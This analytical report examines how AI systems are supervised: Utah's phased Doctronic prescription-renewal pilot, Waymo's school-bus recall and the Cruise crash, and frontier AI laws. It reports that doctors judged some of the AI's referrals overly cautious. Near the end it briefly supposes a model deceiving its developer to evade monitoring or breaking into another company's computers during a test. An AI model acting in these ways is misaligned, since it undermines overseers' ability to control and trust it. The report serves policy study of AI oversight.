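In TEMPO, a clinician supervises the device throughout. Utah is testing whether a medical AI system can work with less supervision as evidence about it accumulates. Under a contract with the state, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. At first, a doctor approves every renewal. Later, doctors will review renewals only after the AI has issued them, and eventually they will check only a sample.

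### Waiving rules by contract

A 2024 state law, SB 149, created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and required it to run a regulatory sandbox. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the state can temporarily waive specific rules to test an AI product in any industry, and then report what it learns to the legislature. The state waives the rules through a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page adds that the agency regulating the industry must also agree. National Law Review describes two earlier agreements, which covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

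Doctronic signed its agreement in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The third party to the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing, normally enforces the rules on who may practise medicine. It agreed not to enforce them when Doctronic's AI authorises a renewal, or against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. This waiver lasts only while Doctronic complies with the agreement, and patients can still sue the company.

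A state can't waive federal law, so the pilot also depends on federal enforcement discretion. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctronic's proposal relied mainly on a study, co-written by the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. The study didn't test prescription renewals, so that evidence had to come from the pilot.

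The agreement lasts 12 months, and the state may extend it once by up to another 12. The first term should have ended in October 2026. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still running, so the state has presumably extended the agreement, although it doesn't seem to have announced this. The Office or the company can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

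### From a request to a renewal

A patient chooses from a list of about 190 medicines and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The list includes common drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Under the agreement, a request then goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the prescription label or pill bottle.
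2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a service that holds records of the medicines patients have received. If it finds one with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.
3. The AI asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a doctor.

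The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan, or renew a controlled substance or any drug that isn't on the list.

Every month, Doctronic must tell the Office how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of those decisions a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also pass on complaints and supply excerpts from a random sample of cases. Doctronic has to report harm to a patient only if it learns of the harm, and the agreement doesn't require it to follow up with every patient. The reports could therefore miss a patient who had a bad reaction and went to hospital without telling Doctronic.

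### Three phases and a disputed threshold

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the 250-case threshold differ. The agreement sets it at the first 250 patients in the whole pilot, whatever medicines they take. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Nonalgorithmic and a Department of Commerce spokesperson have described it similarly. The Office's director can change the plan in writing, so the state may have adopted a stricter threshold after signing, but no such amendment seems to be public.

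The drug list has at least nine classes, so a threshold of 250 approvals for each class would require doctors to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the AI could work alone in all of them.

The pilot's slow progress fits the stricter version. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found it still in phase one seven months after it began, and no announcement of phase two seems to have followed. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, so the pilot had probably passed 250 patients well before then. The state may also have kept doctors in place longer out of caution.

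Before phase two can start, Doctronic must reach the threshold and, according to the Department of Commerce, demonstrate consistent safety. The agreement lists measures for judging this, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Under one of the FDA's change plans, a maker would have to set them in advance.

The agreement also sets no deadline for the reviews in phase two. A doctor who reviews a renewal the same day may be able to stop it before the patient takes any pills, but if the review happens a month later, the patient could have finished a 30-day supply. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will review only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to review every decision.

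### The early results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9%. They considered 69% of the AI's referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither its article nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases.

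Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement, a figure that also appears in the state's results. When the first doctor asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case and usually considered the request unnecessary. The 97% figure counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages would give roughly these results:

| AI's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
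|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Send to a doctor | Appropriate | 193 |
| Send to a doctor | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is the better measure of agreement, because second opinions could only raise the score. A second doctor might have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first had approved, but none seems to have checked them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, but give no figures. Testing this properly would require two doctors to judge the same ordinary cases independently.

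The 22 renewals that neither doctor approved matter most for the later phases, when the AI would send renewals like these straight to a pharmacy. They wouldn't necessarily be harmful, since a doctor may only have wanted to see a recent blood test.

Later data suggest that the system handles a smaller share of requests than the 72% figure implies. Nonalgorithmic cites records obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or about a quarter. The two figures cover different periods. The 2,317 total may also include people who failed the identity check or gave up partway, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

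About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When doctors disagreed with the AI, the reported risk to the patient was at most "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office concluded that the safeguards in place made harm to typical users much less likely.

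Doctronic's own doctors made the judgements used in the agreement figures. They may well have judged fairly, but their employer needs good results to move to the next phase. The state has started an independent review, and the Utah Department of Commerce has announced partnerships with third-party evaluators. No findings seem to be public yet.

There is also little evidence of benefits. The Office has heard that patients like the 24-hour service and support for several languages, but it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. As long as a doctor approves every renewal, the pilot can't show how much time the AI would save doctors.

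### How much a clean record proves

The failure rate can be above zero even when no failures have been observed, as in the TEMPO example of 300 unharmed patients. If each renewal independently has a probability *p* of a serious failure, the chance of no failures in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. When *p* is small, that value is approximately −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

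| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Even if phase one had no serious failures, the system could still fail seriously in about 120 of every 10,000 renewals. The real rate might be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show it.

The bound also applies only to the average across all the medicines. If only ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners, ten clean cases couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 26% for those drugs. Requiring 250 clean cases in each class would be much safer than the threshold in the signed agreement, because it would lower the bound to 1.2% for every class.

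The 3/*n* rule assumes that cases are independent, but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says many patients quickly return to renew a second or third medicine. If the AI misunderstood such a patient's medical history, it could make the same mistake each time.

The rule also depends on reviewers noticing every failure. A doctor who sees only what the AI has gathered can't know about an illness that the patient forgot to mention. Dr Smith, of the state's medical licensing board, raised the same concern, according to minutes published by the State of Utah.

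In phase three, sampling will help the state estimate how often the AI makes mistakes, but it will protect only the patients in the sample. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and three of them contain a serious error. A 10% sample would have a 27% chance of including at least one of the three, and a 5% sample would have a 14% chance. Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, but that model can't detect information a patient left out.

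### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor must check for side effects and new drug interactions and judge whether the dose is right and the medicine still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live.

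The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised similar concerns in a joint letter to the board's chair. It wants clinical decisions to remain grounded in professional judgement and accountability, with AI complementing that judgement rather than replacing it.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Department of Commerce replied the next day that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and it invited the board to help review the data and future proposals. The Office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

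This reply covers phase one, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases, when the AI will issue renewals that no doctor has seen. The state makes a better argument in a memo of 6 May, in which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) points out that doctors often approve ordinary renewals from a queue without much individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give some patients an emergency 30-day refill without the prescriber's approval. The AI should therefore have to meet the standard of ordinary renewals, although there is little national data on how carefully doctors review them.

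In the memo, the Office also considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received, but not whether their kidneys are getting worse or they have a new diagnosis. The Office accepts that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly covers. Even so, it recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why they decline. A strict requirement could exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

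The Office argues that records matter less because the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is weak because, in the same memo, the Office proposes requiring current laboratory results for patients on certain blood thinners and a blood test for those taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

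In response to specific concerns, the Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot and requiring regular doctor's visits for patients taking certain blood thinners or long-term steroids. It wanted Doctronic to delete a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying its limit on damages, the greater of $200 or six months' fees, to claims about renewals. The state's slides list the removal of one drug, better access to records and clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

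The memo appeared 16 days after the board's letter. This speed is an advantage of using a contract, since the state can tighten the rules during the pilot without waiting for new legislation.

### Autonomy in stages

Freyer and colleagues proposed in 2025 that medical AI agents should earn autonomy as clinicians do. Junior doctors work under close supervision at first and gain independence as they show they can be trusted. Utah's phases put a version of this idea into practice, and the state's slides suggest a "digital residency" as one possible step towards licensing AI. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a medical professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for a licensing system that would hold all medical AI to common standards.

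The comparison with doctors fails in two ways. One doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients, while a flaw in the AI could affect everyone in the pilot who takes a particular drug. A company can also change its AI overnight, and the system's earlier record may then no longer describe how it behaves.

Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found some of its referrals overly cautious. In the 1,000-request example, the tuned system might correctly approve some of the 87 cases it had referred unnecessarily, but it might also approve some of the 193 that did need a doctor. The old version's clean record would be of little use in judging this risk, because that version never approved those cases. The agreement does not require a changed system to return to phase one.

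Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, warns of this kind of "scope creep". Once people have accepted a system, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the original received. According to TechTarget, she also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. Better contract terms could resolve both her concerns, whereas the medical board wanted the pilot stopped.

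Utah could borrow from the EU's rule on substantial modifications. Correcting a spelling mistake in the AI's questions wouldn't affect its phase, but if a change let the AI approve cases that it used to refer, doctors would again approve those cases first.

### More pilots and a draft law

Utah had extended the approach to several other companies by October 2026. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. Legion Health's AI also renews prescriptions, but it must hand a patient over to a clinician if it detects pregnancy or signs of suicidality or mania, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. August AI will authorise routine refills, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO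 AI in Oncology, 2026).

Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla Health's can issue a patient's first prescription, though only for topical acne treatments. A doctor approves each prescription in a first stage of 100 patients. In a second stage of 500, the AI issues prescriptions alone and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 cases without an error would leave an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate, well above the 1.2% for Doctronic's first phase. The higher bound is easier to accept for acne creams than for heart drugs, and the AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. The daily reviews also give Nolla's second stage a deadline for checking prescriptions, which Doctronic's second stage lacks.

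On 24 November the Office published draft language for a law that the legislature could consider in 2027. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would let a clinical AI system act without a clinician's prior review only under a mitigation agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Patients could sue whoever controls such a system for malpractice, as they can sue a doctor, which would largely resolve Mello's concern about accountability.

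The draft defines "meaningful review" as the evaluation of a specific output, before it reaches the patient, by a licensed clinician with the authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample of outputs, or checking them after they reach the patient, doesn't count. By this definition, Doctronic's second and third phases involve no meaningful review of the renewals that the AI issues by itself. The first phase involves meaningful review only if the doctors have enough time and information to judge each case.

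## Driverless cars: supervision in use

In Utah, a doctor must at first approve every prescription renewal by Doctronic's AI, before the AI may issue any on its own. American federal law has no such first stage for driverless cars. A company declares that its vehicle meets the safety standards, puts it on the road, and deals with the federal regulator if something goes wrong. Several years of public driving show how well this works when the software changes every few weeks.

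### Self-certification, permits and type approval

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the federal standards for vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) lists brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags among the parts they cover. Manufacturers must certify that their own vehicles comply (NHTSA, 2020). The agency doesn't approve vehicles before they go on sale, but it can test them afterwards.

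These standards assume a human driver, and none of them tests how well software drives. A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet them all without anyone outside the company examining its driving. A company that wants to remove the controls needs an exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. By March 2026 NHTSA had granted one such exemption and was considering another.

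After release, NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report certain crashes within five days if its automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. These include any crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist being hit. Companies report many lesser crashes monthly.

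NHTSA can then open an investigation, which usually takes four to 18 months. If the agency finds a safety defect, it can require a recall, although manufacturers start most recalls themselves. For a robotaxi, a recall is usually a software update sent over the air.

California also requires operating permits, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separately for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The DMV permits cover a company's operations in the state, and the DMV can suspend them immediately if it considers the cars an unreasonable risk.

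The EU, Britain and Japan use type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the maker can sell the vehicle. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls this "verify-but-trust" and the American system "trust-but-verify", and argues that many carmakers find the American system more stringent. That may be true of crash tests, but the United States has no standard for automated driving to verify vehicles against.

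### A software update and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts the behaviour of other road users. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car moved off to clear the road. Testing the old feature and the new prediction method separately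 might not have revealed the danger.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The faulty release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars remotely |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
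| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. NHTSA learned of the problem from the news. Its opening record, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no consumer complaints or crashes, only a media report about an incident in Atlanta, also on 22 September. In that incident, a Waymo with no safety operator on board drove around the front of a bus and along its far side while children were getting off.

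The crash-reporting order could not have alerted NHTSA, because no car had hit anything. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA described crash reports as a primary source of information about possible defects, so it can miss dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. The FDA's incident reports can miss gradual drift in the same way. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

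In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, records of any remote assistance, every relevant software change since March 2020, and changes planned for the next 120 days. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to calculate how often the cars break the rule, and only Waymo could supply it. A company that fails to answer risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

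By then every car already had the fix, but the recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record and gave NHTSA a formal claim to check.

### What happened after the fix

Austin's school district (Austin ISD) has cameras on its buses and kept its own count of violations by Waymo's cars. In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its software updates. In one of the five, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Some of the cars in these five incidents may not yet have had the fix, since Waymo didn't finish updating its fleet until 17 November.

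The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had stopped operating during those hours or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined the district's demand because it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The district could threaten legal action but couldn't order the cars off the road. By 12 December, district officials had pointed to at least three more cases after the update was complete (The Washington Times, 2025).

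One later case had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo with nobody inside that stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

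The August fault caused cars to move wrongly without human input, so correcting it couldn't have prevented a person's wrong answer. Here the car was behaving safely until it received a reply from remote assistance, which resembles real-time supervision. A better design might keep the car from passing an extended stop arm regardless of the worker's answer.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were driven by people. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The comparison with human drivers matters for judging the overall risk, but it doesn't excuse a fault that one company can correct in thousands of cars at once.

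In November 2026 NHTSA opened its new inquiry, a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed. NHTSA will examine why, and the query could lead to another recall. Opening the query does not establish that the fix failed, since some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as in January.

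Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Citations are a poor measure, because they depend on a camera or a police officer seeing the car, and schools close in summer. Violations per bus encountered would be a better measure. NHTSA has asked for the figures needed to calculate this, but it has withheld even the total number of incidents from its public summary as confidential.

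### Cruise and the missing part of a crash

The investigation of Waymo began with a public video. Regulators at first missed the worst part of a crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, because Cruise held the video.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

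Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said that the video Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections sometimes interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and hostility towards regulators, and found no proof of a deliberate plan to mislead them.

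Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although its staff knew about it by then. That omission is harder to explain by a bad connection.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It cited the risk from the cars and the company's misrepresentation of their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

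The penalties came much later, in 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The permit suspension cost Cruise far more than the fines because it stopped the business. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

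A regulator that relies on a company's data therefore needs the original recordings, including what happened after the impact. In its 2025 request to Waymo, NHTSA required video of any reportable crash from 30 seconds before contact until the car had come to rest, and it defined the crash to include any safety-relevant activity after the collision. A recording that ended when the Cruise car first stopped would not have met this requirement.

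The regulator also needs sources of information that the company doesn't control. The other agency told the DMV about the dragging, and Austin's bus cameras recorded violations that didn't appear in any crash report. Without such sources, the regulator can't easily check whether a company is being honest until after an accident.

Companies can report crashes promptly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and, by Waymo's account, had minor injuries. NHTSA still opened an investigation, because a careful driver might have driven more slowly past a school at that time of day.

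### Approval combined with monitoring

The UN's vehicle regulations, which many countries apply through type approval, cover software updates. Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires a carmaker to have an audited system for managing them. The carmaker must record which software each vehicle runs and check before every update whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the carmaker must get the approval extended before sending out the update. Other updates can go ahead without a new decision.

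This is close to the AI Act's rule on substantial modifications and has the same weakness, because the maker is the first to judge its own update. Waymo's change to its prediction method would probably have needed an extension, as it affected how the car drove. The authority might still not have caught the fault, because that would have required a test in which the car waits for a school bus and also calculates that it is in the way.

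Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes. The car must record when the system was in control, and the authority tests the car and audits how the maker manages safety. The UN's vehicle forum has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, which it plans to adopt in 2026. The draft combines an audit of the maker, a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), physical tests and reporting on cars in use.

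Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval before use with supervision in use. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it as meeting a standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. A named company then remains responsible for how the car drives. The government must monitor authorised vehicles and report on them every year, and inspectors can investigate incidents without having to establish blame. If a car falls short, the government can fine the company, require changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

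The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be personally liable. The penalties are heavier if the missing information leads to a death or serious injury. This rule gives the people who prepare a report a personal reason to include everything, whereas Cruise's fines punished the company after the event. The rule is untested because the full scheme isn't yet running. The government plans to introduce the scheme in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit.

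Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the US federal government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. These could supply the missing standard, but they are not yet in force. In California, police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule, but a 2024 law lets them issue a notice to the company, starting in July 2026.

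The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would set federal safety standards, allow cars without steering wheels and override state laws on automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it in February, but it doesn't appear to have become law. If it ended California's power to suspend permits, Congress would need to give NHTSA a similar power. In the Cruise case, California suspended the permits within about three weeks, while the federal penalty took almost a year.

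### How safe the cars have been

Most of the evidence on robotaxi safety comes from Waymo or its partners. The Congressional Research Service cites a Waymo analysis of about seven million miles, which found 85% fewer crashes with injuries and 57% fewer crashes reported to police than among comparable human drivers. It also cites an insurance claims study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which found no bodily injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims.

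Waymo's researchers repeated the comparison in 2025 with 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated that, compared with human drivers on similar roads in those cities, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The crash reports they used are public, so outsiders can check much of the work. The exact percentage is uncertain because very few serious crashes had occurred, and the results apply only to the cities and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate.

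Deaths are much harder to measure. About 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet no safer than the average driver would often cover tens of millions of miles without a death. The table treats deaths as independent events, which is slightly wrong because one crash can kill several people.

| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the average human rate | Chance of no deaths at that rate |
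|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.08 | 92% |
| 57 million | 0.7 | 50% |
| 100 million | 1.2 | 30% |
| 250 million | 3.0 | 5% |

By the 3/*n* rule used for Utah's renewals, a fleet needs about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human average. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, it would have needed about 75 more weeks to reach 250 million.

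A fleet that has had some deaths needs far more miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below the human average. Over 6.4 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 77 deaths and the fleet about 61. The usual margin of error becomes small enough to separate the two numbers only at around that distance, which would take about 60 years at two million miles a week. A much larger safety advantage would show up sooner.

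All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. The Congressional Research Service points out that frequent updates make any count of miles weaker evidence, because the new version may drive differently. The school-bus fault, for example, arrived after the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles. Those miles were still evidence about Waymo's engineering in general, but not about the new behaviour.

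Less serious events can reveal a problem much earlier. Austin had been recording about 1.5 violations a week. If the fix had made no difference, the chance of two full school weeks without a violation would have been about 5%. A regulator could have used a simple test like this to judge the fix before the end of 2025. The cases the district reported in December were already a warning, but NHTSA didn't open its formal inquiry into the remedy until almost a year after the update.

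### What recalls fixed, and who was exposed first

Waymo decided on the fix on 30 October and had installed it remotely on its whole fleet 18 days later. An ordinary recall depends on owners bringing in their cars, and some never do. Waymo has since used recalls for other faults. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871. These numbers are so large because the cars share their software, so faults spread across the fleet as easily as fixes do.

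Finding the problem took longer than distributing the fix. Eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last updated car, and Waymo received 12 citations linked to the fault in that time. No child was hit, but the children getting off those buses were exposed to a software version that nobody outside the company had assessed. In the Cruise case, a woman was seriously injured before anyone corrected the software's response to a collision.

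It is less clear that Waymo should have accepted Austin's demand to stop operating for about eight hours each school day. If its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers, replacing them with ordinary taxis at the busiest times could have led to more crashes. But the company was judging its own fix while the district's cameras were recording new violations. Until several school weeks had passed without a violation, Waymo could have routed its cars away from roads where buses stop, or made them wait for a bus to withdraw its stop arm. This narrower restriction would have kept most of any safety benefit.

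## Frontier AI laws that do not approve each model

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, but companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have no federal standards to meet. California requires the largest of these companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. The EU also asks for a report on each of the riskiest models, but the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply. But in June 2026 the US government began to influence when new models reach the public, and a bill in Congress would require approval for each one.

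### What California, New York and Illinois require

SB 53 has applied in California since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have trained such a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

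A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, what results would make it act, and how it decides whether to release a model. The framework must also cover how the developer protects its model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from theft. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might carry out a cyberattack itself without meaningful human oversight.

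Under SB 53, a developer sets its own limits but must follow them. It must review its framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A developer can therefore legally loosen its limits as long as it publicly explains the change.

A developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments in this report and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Each large developer explains in its framework what it counts as a substantial modification. The EU applies a similar test to high-risk systems, but a substantial modification there can require a new conformity assessment rather than just a new report, as in California.

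New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
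| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test and did little damage, the developer might not have to report it. The federal crash-reporting order had the same weakness when Waymo's cars drove past school buses without hitting anyone.

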